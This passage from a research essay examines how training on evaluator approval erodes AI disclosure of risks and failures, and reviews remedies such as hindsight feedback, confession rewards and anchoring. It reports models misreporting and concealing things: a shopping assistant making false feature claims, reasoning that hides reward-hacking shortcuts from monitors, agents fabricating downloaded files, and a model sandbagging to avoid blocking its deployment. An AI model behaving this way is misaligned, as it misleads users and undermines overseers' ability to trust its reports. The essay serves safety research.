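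Models detected inserted lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism handles gaps poorly because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised performance by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

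All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. An ordinary file-comparison program could also solve the task perfectly, so an evaluator who has the complete original doesn't need a language model to find what is missing.

### Why q for plans could be different

The judges in these studies had a reference answer, a clean version or a complete original to work from. An evaluator of a new plan usually has to work out unaided what the plan should have mentioned, which could make q lower. But q could be higher for a specialist who always asks about backups after seeing many migrations fail, or for an evaluator who can find the danger by inspecting the database.

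The omissions in these studies also hadn't been selected by training to get past the judge. *AbsenceBench*, for example, removed lines at random. Training on approval would favour omissions that the evaluator tends to miss, so a catch rate measured on the starting model's outputs could overestimate the rate for the trained model.

This selection matters because q differs between risks. Suppose an evaluator catches 60% of omissions of a familiar risk, such as a missing backup, but only 10% of omissions of an obscure one, such as a conflict between two versions of a software library. The average is 35%, above the 29% threshold at which disclosure starts to earn more approval from the lenient evaluator, but a planner can treat the two risks differently. In a plan with only the familiar risk, omission earns 38% approval, compared with 60% for disclosure. In a plan with only the obscure risk,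 omission earns 73%. Training would therefore favour stating the risk that the evaluator would probably have thought of anyway and leaving out the one that the evaluator would probably miss.

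## What happens to admissions and unfavourable facts during training

If evaluators rarely catch omissions, training on their approval should make omissions more common. Experiments have measured how training affects other kinds of disclosure: what a shopping assistant tells customers about missing features, whether a model's written reasoning mentions its shortcuts, and whether models admit that they failed to solve a problem. Disclosure fell when the reward discouraged it, and varied widely from one training run to the next when the reward did not depend on it.

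### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied an AI assistant that has more information than its customer. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to its truth. In a simulated shop, the customer sees three products of the same kind, such as televisions, and their prices. The assistant also has a list of eight features for each product. The customer asks which product has a particular feature, such as an OLED display, and then decides whether to buy anything.

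The researchers turned 1,200 of these scenarios into 3,600 by varying what the assistant knew about the cheapest product:

- **Positive.** The product has the feature that the customer wants.
- **Unknown.** The list does not specify whether it does, so an honest assistant would admit that it does not know.
- **Negative.** The product lacks the feature.

They varied the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to find the feature at the lowest price, and so would be especially disappointed by an admission that this product lacks it or might lack it.

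Another language model labelled what the assistant's replies claimed about the feature. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B before and after training on customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present | Left it uncertain | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
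| Negative | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the assistant admitted most of the gaps in its knowledge and most of the missing features. Afterwards, it admitted about one gap in ten and one missing feature in four. Llama 2 7B changed similarly. Its rate of positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unknown and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent.

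These figures also show that training made the assistant's claims that a product had the feature almost worthless to a customer as evidence. The three conditions were equally common in the test, so 33% of products had the feature listed. Before training, the list backed about 73% of Llama 3's claims that the product had the feature. After training, it backed only 39%, barely more than the share of products with the feature listed.

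After training, the assistant made negative claims less than half as often. Those it did make were about as reliable as before, with 79% correct compared with 75% before training.

In one published example, a customer insists on an OLED television, but the product list doesn't specify the display type for two of the three products. Before training, Llama 2's reply included this fact. After training, its reply described the two televisions as potentially delivering "superior picture quality with deeper blacks" and left out that their display type was unspecified.

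The customer in this experiment asks directly about the feature, so the assistant has to either address it or conspicuously avoid the question. But an evaluator of a plan may not know what to ask.

### Where the training feedback came from

The trained models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Both papers describe the training as RLHF, but the feedback came from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than from people. Llama played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two services. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice they studied, and used 10,000 for training.

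The simulated customer gave this feedback right after the conversation, before learning whether the product had the feature. It also could not see the list, so it had little chance of catching a false claim. This means *q* in the omission condition was close to zero by design. The experiment therefore shows what training does when evaluators cannot check unfavourable facts, but not how often real evaluators are in that position.

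*RLHS* also measured whether the customer got a good deal. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1. As training progressed, Llama 2's satisfaction ratings rose while its average score on this measure fell below zero, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing.

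The group later tested the trained models on 200 people, half of whom used a Llama 3 assistant trained on immediate feedback. This half gave the assistant an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 after the conversation. The average fell to 2.65 once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Their purchases scored −0.16 on average.

The study with people confirms that the trained assistant could mislead real customers as well as simulated ones. It doesn't measure how much of the problem training caused, because no participants used the original model. The other participants used an assistant trained with one possible remedy, which is to collect feedback after a simulated outcome.

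### Misleading without a false statement

The labels in the table capture outright claims, but an assistant can also mislead customers with true statements. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. Their example is an adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Paltering is the behaviour in the experiment closest to omitting a risk from a plan.

In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after training and unverified claims by 55.6%. The share of the assistant's replies that earned the top satisfaction rating also rose sharply, to more than 80%.

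Paltering also became more closely associated with bad purchases. The researchers used a regression to estimate separately how four kinds of misleading language were related to the purchase score. Before training, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower. After training, the difference was 0.89, larger than for unverified claims (0.53). This is a correlation, so the assistant may have paltered more in situations where a bad purchase was already likely.

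The paltering results depend more on an AI judge than the results in the table do. It is usually clear whether a reply claims that a television has an OLED display, but whether a true statement misleads is a matter of opinion. When people labelled the four kinds of misleading language, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The AI judge matched the majority opinion 70–90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of the people agreed.

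The changes were much smaller outside the shopping task that the reward covered. In 2,400 scenarios where assistants gave other kinds of advice, the four kinds of misleading language increased by 7.9% to 9.9%. Training an assistant to please shoppers may therefore make it somewhat less forthcoming when it gives other advice.

### What the assistant seemed to believe

An assistant that makes more false claims may have become worse at recognising the truth, or it may still recognise the truth but report it less often. To tell which, Liang and colleagues asked the model about the product's features in a separate multiple-choice question. They treated the probability it assigned to an answer as its internal belief and compared this with what it had told the customer.

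After training, the model claimed much more often that a feature was present, especially when its answer to the separate question indicated that this was unlikely. The researchers conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

They summarise the mismatch in an index,

index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and claim|.

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly and 1 if the two have no linear relationship. Training raised the index by 0.285. The association between the product list and the model's claims also weakened, from 0.575 to 0.269, where 1 is a perfect association.

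The index cannot distinguish a model that ignores its beliefs from one that misreports them in only one direction. For example, a model might believe a feature is present in half of all cases, and claim the feature in all of those cases and in two thirds of the others. Its index would be about 0.55, although it never denies a feature that it believes is there. The shopping assistant's behaviour looks more like this pattern than like complete indifference, since it almost never denied a feature that the product had.

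A multiple-choice answer is also an imperfect measure of belief, because the model may process the question differently when it is talking to a customer. Still, the model could use the information in another format, which suggests that training had not simply erased it.

Positive claims increased by 64 percentage points when the feature was unknown and 56 points when it was absent. The researchers found that the effect was significantly larger for unknown features even after allowing for the different starting rates. In the unknown cases, the assistant had no evidence against its claim, so it was bluffing rather than hiding a fact. If the same held for plans, training on approval could remove statements such as "I have not checked last night's backup" more readily than statements of a known danger.

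### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also directly penalize the words that disclose a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to pass a program's tests without solving the problem. But if the text affects the reward, a model can avoid a penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning.

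Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), describes how Google tried to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small training run that was "not part of any production model", so the figures do not describe the training of Gemini 4 Argon itself.

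During the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

The 61% figure is based on counts of particular terms, and the model could still mention a shortcut while using fewer of the terms that Google counted. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their signs in the solutions did, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%.

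Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the reward, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would usually be.

Such pressure resembles an evaluator who becomes stricter about stated risks but no better at finding hidden ones. In both cases, training penalises disclosure more heavily but still rewards the underlying behaviour. If the penalty had reliably applied to the shortcuts themselves, the model would have had a reason to stop taking them.

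A model may write out its reasoning mainly to work out an answer, whereas a plan is meant to persuade or inform an evaluator. Google could also look for shortcuts in the finished solutions, but the evaluator of a plan has to decide before there is any result to inspect.

Developers can also create this pressure by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic mistakenly exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to its training signal in around 8% of training episodes. Redwood counts at least one earlier incident at Anthropic. The 8% figure does not measure how much the mistake changed what the model disclosed.

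### Rewarding only success

Developers often train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reward them only for correct answers. This outcome-only training neither rewards nor deliberately punishes a model for admitting that it failed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University and Anthropic, tested how such training affects these admissions.

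In their main task, Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. A program can therefore check with certainty whether the answer is right.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they had already fine-tuned on examples that included failure reports. Before further training, the model admitted 67.7% of its failures. They then trained it 20 times for 300 steps each, changing only the random seed, which affected the order of the problems and the random sampling of the model's answers.

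By the end of training, the 20 models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the problems. Their rates of admitting failure varied more, from 25.7% to 90.3%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the solve rate.

Suppose two of these models each fail 60 out of 100 problems. About 45 failures would come without an admission from the model with the lowest admission rate, and about six from the model with the highest. A developer who compared only their solve rates would consider the models equally good.

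The average admission rate was 62.8%, close to the starting rate. Ten models admitted failure more often than the starting model, and ten less often. The results varied so much that chance could easily produce a five-point drop in the average. Outcome-only training made admissions unpredictable, but the experiment provides little evidence that it generally suppressed them.

When a model did not admit failure, it either stopped without comment, which is closer to an omission, or presented a wrong answer as correct. The false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

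Feng and colleagues found similar instability in other models:

| Model | Training runs | Admission of failure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |

The largest model had no special training in reporting failure, so the researchers asked it to do so in the prompt. Its figures come from an automatic detector that missed some admissions. People who read the answers without knowing which run they came from corrected the figures, which raised the range to between 17.3% and 100%. The solve rate also varied much more than it did for the small models, so this experiment is weaker evidence that admissions are especially unstable.

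A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen also gave unstable results. Across 19 runs, the share of its failures that were false claims of success ranged from 2% to 59%. Its admissions also varied widely on a different task, finding the shortest path through a network. Another reinforcement learning algorithm produced a smaller spread.

### Ten continuations of one run

Different random seeds change many things at once. To narrow down the cause, Feng and colleagues paused a training run at step 150 and saved everything needed to resume it, including the model, the optimiser's internal state and the state of the random-number generator. They resumed from this saved state ten times, keeping the remaining problems in the same order and changing only the random choices the model made while writing its later answers.

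The ten continuations started from the same half-trained model and trained on the same remaining problems, but at step 300 they admitted between 11.2% and 88.0% of their failures. Their solve rates varied much less.

This was the widest spread in eight such tests. The median standard deviation within a test was 10 percentage points, so most sets of continuations stayed much closer together. But even typical variation would matter to someone relying on the model's reports, and a satisfactory result halfway through training would not guarantee the final behaviour.

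Even smaller changes had large effects. Computers usually process a batch of training examples in pieces. Splitting the batch differently wouldn't affect the result in exact arithmetic, but it changes how the computer rounds some numbers. With the random seed fixed, six hardware and software configurations that differed only in this way produced admission rates from 18.6% to 84.8%. When the researchers repeated a configuration exactly, they got an identical model all five times.

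A rounding difference can slightly change which answers the model produces, without systematically favouring honesty or concealment. Training on those answers changes what the model produces next, so these small differences can accumulate over many steps.

### Why admissions drift

The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why the admission rate could change during training. Two failed answers to the same problem get the same reward, whether or not they admit failure. If training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, the odds of one answer relative to the other should stay as they were before training. Feng and colleagues left out this penalty in their main runs, as some modern training methods do. Without it, a policy that admits every failure and one that admits none can get exactly the same reward.

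The researchers tested whether this instability was specific to bad news. They fine-tuned the model on examples that sometimes included the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt indicating when to use it. After outcome-only training, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. In another version, the model learned to use the phrase when the prompt ended with "Marker: A" and to omit it when the prompt ended with "Marker: B". The model followed this rule perfectly in all 20 runs at step 150, and in 19 of them at step 300.

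A neutral phrase can therefore be as unstable as an admission. The phrase survived training when a clear rule specified when to use it, even though the later reward did not depend on that rule. This suggests that a habit of disclosing risks might survive training better if the model had learned exactly when to disclose them, although a rule about risks would be harder to specify than a rule about two markers.

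Training can also discourage admissions of failure, even when the reward appears neutral towards them. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. It makes all the words in the better attempts more likely and all the words in the worse ones less likely, including words that had no effect on the answer. Admissions of failure appear in failed attempts, so they become less likely too. This effect worked against reporting in all 517 groups of attempts where the researchers could examine it.

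In three pairs of runs, protecting the report's words from this blame raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger tests, with up to 20 pairs, did not show that the protection reliably made runs more alike. Misplaced blame can therefore lower the admission rate, but it doesn't explain the spread between runs.

The same problem could affect a planner trained only on whether its plans succeed. Dangerous plans fail more often, and an honest planner puts more warnings in them, so warnings would appear more often in failed plans. Training could then make warnings less common even if they never caused a failure. An algorithm that compares plans for the same task would produce this effect only if some of those plans were safer than others.

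Feng and colleagues also examined where in an answer the admission fails. Across 40 combinations of trained models and report wordings, the median probability that a model reached a point where a report could begin was 95.2%, but what the models did next varied widely.

The starting model had learned to leave a blank line before its failure report. When the researchers inserted this break, admissions became more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent. For this model and format, a cue to begin the report mattered more than extra evidence of failure. Other formats had a different weak point.

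These tests do not show whether a model that stayed silent had recognised its mistake. A model that said nothing after failing a Countdown problem may have known about the mistake and left it out, or may not have known, whereas the shopping assistant had access to the relevant facts. Feng and colleagues could reduce the variation between runs by penalising changes to how the model responds when it fails, though in their small models this also lowered the solve rate.

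### Agents that hide failed steps

The shopping and Countdown experiments used small models that researchers trained for the purpose, but models in public use also leave out unfavourable facts. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models as agents on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. "Upward" refers to a subordinate who misleads a superior.

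The researchers broke something in each task, for example by disabling the tool for reading a file, supplying a file that did not contain the answer, or asking for a document that did not exist online. They never asked the agent to deceive anyone. They count a final report as upward deception if it makes the task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions shows, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

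When GPT-4.1 could not open the file it had been asked to read, it gave an answer without reporting the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate among the 11 models tested. Kimi K2 had the highest rate, at 97.5%. GPT-5 judged the reports and was also one of the models tested.

In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but a file with a similar name was available. GLM-4.5 used the substitute without disclosing it in 90% of cases, while Llama 3.1 405B rarely did so. Other agents failed to download a document, wrote a fake version and saved it as though the download had worked. The judge counted an agent as honest if it disclosed the fabrication anywhere, even through a hint in the fake document.

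These results show that agents can conceal failures without encouragement from the user, but not that training on approval taught them to do so. Guo and colleagues tested finished models, which had been trained in different ways, and did not compare them with earlier versions. Outcome-only training, human preferences and fine-tuning examples could all have contributed.

Strict output formats also made concealment more common, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer leaves no obvious place to report a broken tool. Instructions meant to prevent concealment had only a limited effect. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

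Concealing a failed step resembles omitting a risk more than giving a wrong answer does, because the agent has received an error message and leaves it out. But the agent is reporting work it has already done, so someone could find the omission by comparing the report with the record of its actions. A planner describes what might happen, so a risk it leaves out may not appear in any record yet.

### The missing measurement

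None of the studies here measured how often a planner disclosed risks before and after training on approval. The shopping experiment used the reward most like approval, but the customer asked about the unfavourable fact, so the model did not have to volunteer it. Google's run put pressure on the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Feng and colleagues studied admissions after the model had failed, and their reward did not depend on an evaluator's approval.

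A direct test would need plans with dangers that the planner had demonstrably received information about, such as a warning from a database tool. Otherwise, the researchers could not tell whether the planner had left out a danger it knew about or had never known about it. They would also have to count plans that removed the danger separately from plans that kept it without mentioning it, because the number of warnings could also fall if the planner had learned to make safer plans.

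Such a test would also need several training runs. The range of Feng and colleagues' 20 main runs suggests a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between models trained in the same way. If risk disclosure varied as much, a single trained model could differ from its starting point by up to about 33 points by chance. Averaging 20 runs would reduce that margin to about 7 or 8 points.

By this rough standard, chance is unlikely to explain the increase in the shopping assistant's false claims. The four increases in positive claims about unknown or absent features ranged from 52 to 64 points across the two models. But Liang and colleagues calculated their error margins by repeating the evaluation, not the training, so the effect could be considerably larger or smaller in another training run. Chance could explain the 25-point rise in unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run, and the evidence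 for a real effect there comes more from the comparison run.

Researchers are beginning to develop more general ways to measure these changes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A framework like this might help separate two pressures on a planner to omit warnings. Evaluators may dislike stated risks, and the training algorithm may penalise warnings because they appear in plans that fail. These pressures would call for different corrections, since the first comes from how people judge a plan and the second from how the algorithm assigns credit.

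## Changes to evaluation that could protect disclosure

Training on approval favours leaving out a risk when the evaluator catches too few omissions. The lenient evaluator in the earlier example catches 20% of them (*q* = 20%), but disclosure would earn more approval only if *q* were above about 29%. Researchers have tried several changes to training that could make it favour disclosure instead.

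| Change | What it could do for disclosure |
|---|---|
| Feedback after the consequences appear | Raise q, because the harm exposes the omission |
| A separate reward for honest reports | Stop an admission from costing the planner approval |
| A penalty for drifting from the starting policy | Limit how far training can move disclosure |
| Arguments for and against an output | Raise q by pointing the evaluator to possible problems |
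| Labels that describe the evaluator | Let a developer request the behaviour that suits a better evaluator |

The experiments covered shopping advice, short answers and arithmetic, so applying their results to the database migration plan takes some extrapolation.

### Feedback after the consequences appear

Liang and colleagues designed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation to remedy the premature ratings in their shopping experiment. The customer still talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, but then sees a language model's simulation of the outcome before choosing the better of two services.

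An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the assistant can raise those expectations with false claims. The assistant cannot change the simulated outcome this way if the simulator never sees the conversation.

When Llama 2 was trained on immediate ratings, customers had an average purchase score of −0.71, where buying nothing scores 0. Training with hindsight raised the score to 0.18 but lowered satisfaction from 0.97 to 0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1.

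In the study with 200 people, the half who used the hindsight-trained Llama 3 assistant averaged 0.43 on their purchases, while the other half averaged −0.16. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 23% in the first group and 64% in the second. Both groups gave almost the same ratings right after the conversation (3.69 and 3.74 out of 5), so honesty lowered real people's approval of the assistant only slightly.

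The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself, in place of a model ten times its size, the purchase score still reached 0.12.

Hindsight evaluation suits plans because evaluators don't have to predict what a plan will do. A developer could run the database migration on a copy of the database and show the evaluator the resulting customer table, with the names missing. The migration deletes the names every time it runs, so evaluators would catch nearly every plan that failed to mention the deletion.

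However, hindsight evaluation rewards disclosure only if somebody can act on it. If a plan discloses the deletion but is carried out unchanged, the names are still lost. The simulation therefore has to include the evaluator's response, such as copying the names first, just as the shopping simulation includes the customer's decision.

Rarer harms take more simulations to expose. Suppose that the lenient evaluator also catches an omission whenever the harm appears in a simulation. If the harm appears in a share *h* of simulations, running one simulation per plan raises q, the chance of catching the omission, from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8h. That passes the 29% threshold only when h is above about 11%. A harm that appears in one simulation in twenty would need three simulations per plan to pass the threshold, and a harm that appears in one in a thousand would need 114. This assumes that one bad outcome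 among 114 would turn the evaluator against the plan.

Late harms need a long simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback from a limited window approaches ideal feedback as the window grows, with an error of at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where N is the number of steps in the window and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is one day and γ is 0.99, a 30-day window can miss up to 73% of the total value at stake, and a one-year window up to 2.5%. The missing names would show up within minutes, but an incomplete backup might not matter until a disk fails months later.

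A simulator also cannot reveal a danger it does not represent. In the shop, the outcome depended on one feature of one product, but many plans involve complex processes with many stages. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture the consequences of such processes.

### A separate reward for reporting

Another approach leaves the evaluator unchanged and rewards the model for honesty in a separate output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a message asks it to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and report any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this "confession" for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues,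 2026) compares this arrangement to a tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep their gains.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess averaged 4.4%. Taken literally, this is a share of all responses, not of violations. The model therefore did not confess to about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of its responses, or 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

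A further experiment tested whether confessions stay accurate when the judge is poor. The model being trained had to write sentences of specified lengths, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to fool the judge by adding false word counts, such as "(12)", after its sentences. The judge became worse at spotting sentences of the wrong length, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of these failures.

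Barak and colleagues explain this with a programming example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking it earns more reward. If the model can show how it cheated, and the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, confessing earns more than trying to fool the judge again.

This argument works best when the model has a specific fault to point to. A judge can easily confirm that a sentence has 14 words instead of 12, but checking the statement "I found no problems" can be as hard as checking the whole answer. A model that could predict which denials the judge would accept might get as much reward for denying a fault, or for admitting a minor one and omitting a serious one, as for disclosing everything.

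According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. Training also appeared to make confessions worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it did so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment. They also warn that a model might confess honestly when questioned but not disclose things nobody thought to ask about.

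A confession describes something that has already happened, so a judge can compare it with a record. For the migration plan, the judge could check statements such as "I have not checked last night's backup" and "the tool warned me about data loss". A statement such as "there is a 5% chance that the backup is incomplete" is harder to check, because the record of the planner's actions doesn't show whether the estimate is right, and finding a complete backup later would not prove it wrong.

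The report would also have to reach the evaluator before the plan goes ahead. But if the evaluator rejects the plan because of the report, and training uses that rejection, the model again loses approval for admitting a danger. A developer could avoid this by basing the plan's reward on a judgment made without the report, and showing the report only to people who approve real plans. The plan itself might still leave out the danger, so those people would need to read both the plan and the report.

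Such a reward also has to start before the model stops reporting failures altogether. In programming experiments by Feng and colleagues, rewarding failure reports could increase or restore them while the model still produced some, but once it had stopped, there were no reports to reward.

### Holding reporting steady

Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's existing habit of reporting, without rewarding it. Their method, reference anchoring, penalised the model for moving away from its starting policy, but only on answers that were wrong and correctly formatted. It aims to reduce the instability between training runs described earlier. The table shows the standard deviation of admission rates between runs.

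| Model and task | Spread without anchoring | Spread with anchoring | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 18.9 points | 8.9 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 28.1 points | 9.0 points | +6.9 points |

On the shortest-path task, anchoring reduced the 1.5B model's spread by about 70% and its solve rate by 8.3 points.

Part of the benefit for the small model came from slower learning. An earlier checkpoint without anchoring, chosen because it solved about as many problems as the anchored models, had a spread of 13.9 points. Anchoring still improved on that by about a third.

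The 7B model also admitted failure more often. Anchoring reduced its false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent failures from 21% to 2%. The small model's average admission rate hardly changed. The 7B result comes from 19 pairs of runs on one task, and Feng and colleagues do not conclude that the drawbacks of anchoring disappear in larger models.

Another experiment tested which part of a failed answer needs anchoring. Anchoring only the failed reasoning worked about as well as anchoring the whole answer and had a similar downside. Anchoring only the last part, or a short stretch around the point where a report could begin, had no detectable effect, but the penalty on such short stretches may have been too weak. A developer probably cannot protect a plan's risk section by freezing its wording and letting everything before it change.

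In Countdown, a program identifies the wrong answers, but nobody knows which plans are bad until someone carries them out. The developer of a planner might therefore have to anchor every plan. When Feng and colleagues anchored all answers, the spread fell to 6.9 points, but the small model solved 2.4 percentage points fewer problems than when they anchored only the failures.

Anchoring also preserves the starting model's behavior, so if that model mentions unchecked backups in only 40% of the plans where they matter, the trained model will probably do much the same. In addition, the reward in these experiments did not depend on reporting, whereas an evaluator who dislikes stated risks gives reporting a lower reward. With β at 5, the lenient evaluator's preference multiplied the odds of omission by 1.35. Doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy would halve β and reduce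 this factor to about 1.16, so omission would still become more likely.

### Better-informed evaluators

Evaluators catch more omissions when they have more information. In the rerun of the reading experiment, accuracy rose when the reward model and the policy both had access to the full stories. When checking the material would take too long, giving evaluators an argument against the output might help instead.

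Palod and colleagues compared five ways of presenting an AI's answers in their study of false trust. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The "for and against" group saw another model's arguments on both sides of the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | False-approval rate | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% | 47.3% |
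| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 54% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 51% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |

Showing participants arguments on both sides produced the least false trust and the lowest false-approval rate. These participants also accepted more correct answers than those who saw only the answer, so the arguments did not simply make people suspicious. Participants who saw the full reasoning were equally accurate overall (60.4%), but they accepted more of both the correct and incorrect answers.

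The evidence is tentative. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points in the false-approval rate, twice the difference between the two-sided and answer-only groups. The advantage of showing both arguments also depended on whether participants thought they could solve the problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, false trust was 35.7% with both arguments and 51.0% with the answer alone. When they had no idea how to solve it, false trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning (43.9%) than with both arguments (45.9%).

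A second model could write the case against approving the migration plan, and a good case would mention that the update deletes the name column. If the second model exposed half of the omissions that the lenient evaluator would miss, the chance of catching an omission, q, would rise from 20% to 60%. Plans that omit the risk would then have a 38% approval rate, compared with 60% for plans that disclose it.

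The critic would need the tool's warning, or enough access to the database to discover the danger. It would also need a different reward from the planner's. If the planner wrote the objections itself and were rewarded when its plan was approved, training would favour weak objections for the same reason it favours omissions.

### Labels that describe the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the imperfect feedback but describe the evaluator in each training prompt. When the model is in use, the developer describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

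In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt included the evaluator's "suggestibility", a score *s* from 0.5 to 1.5. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for approving it. The researchers then tested the model with a suggestibility of zero, a value not used in training.

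The model trained with labels wrongly approved 21.6% of answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. Its accuracy was 73.8%, while the other model's was 51.5%. Random labels brought no improvement, so the benefit did not come from the extra text alone.

The error and accuracy figures for ordinary training add up to almost 100%, which suggests that 47.9% is a share of all answers, including correct ones. If so, and if about half of the users' answers were wrong, the model without labels approved nearly every wrong answer, and the model with labels approved a little under half of them.

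These averages combine very uneven results. Training worked in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model kept agreeing with users. If those three stayed at 47.9%, the successful runs averaged about 8%. A developer would need a reliable measure of correctness to tell the successful runs from the failed ones.

The arithmetic task also made the lesson fairly easy to learn. Whenever the suggestibility score was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than approving it. If the scores were evenly spread, honesty earned more in half of the training, and the model could tell from the labels when it did.

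A second experiment, on political writing, lacked this help because all the training articles leaned left or right. When the articles were correctly labeled in training and the model was asked for unbiased writing in the test, an automated judge rated 64.8% of the responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented less than half of the decline caused by the slanted training.

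For migration plans, a label could record how each evaluator reached a verdict, such as "read the summary for two minutes" or "inspected the database and the tool's log". If plans that omitted the deletion won approval only from hurried evaluators, the model could learn to associate the omission with hurried evaluation, and the developer could then ask for plans that would pass a thorough inspection. But the developer must know which evaluators were reliable. If all of them overlooked conflicts between software libraries, the labels would not show which approvals this mistake affected.

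### Long lists of trivial risks

If training rewards disclosure, a planner might list every risk it can think of. OpenAI's reward for confessions depends partly on how well they cover uncertainties, and a long list could score well on that. If a migration plan mentions the deletion among 40 risks and the evaluator has time to check only five at random, the evaluator has a one-in-eight chance of checking the deletion.

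Takáts (2006) models this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, using banks that must report suspicious transactions. A bank pays a fine if prosecutors uncover money laundering that it did not report, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. As fines rise, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious. If it reports every transaction, its reports carry no information. Takáts argues that this fits what happened in the United States, where fines and reports rose while prosecutions fell, although those trends could have other causes.

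The proposed remedies are lower fines and a fee for each report. However, the problem is not inevitable. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

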